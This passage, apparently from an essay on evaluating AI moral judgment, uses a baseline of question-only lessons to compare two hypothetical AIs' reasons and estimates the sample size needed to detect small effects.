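Researchers could use the lesson with questions as a baseline. For AI A, reasons add 8 − 6 = 2 points to what its questions achieve alone, while for AI B they take away 6 points. These differences are better evidence of each AI's judgment than the total gains are, because subtracting the baseline removes much of the benefit of being made to think. They are also small. If every answer were independent and pupils scored 66 per cent after the questions and 68 per cent after the reasons, researchers would need nearly 9,000 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting AI A's 2 points.

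The best way to teach people moral judgment may therefore differ from the best way to test the AI's. A school that wanted its students to judge well could reasonably use the AI's questions without knowing whether the AI was wise. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI's verdict on a case as hard as Daniel's would need it to commit to reasons that could turn out to be bad.
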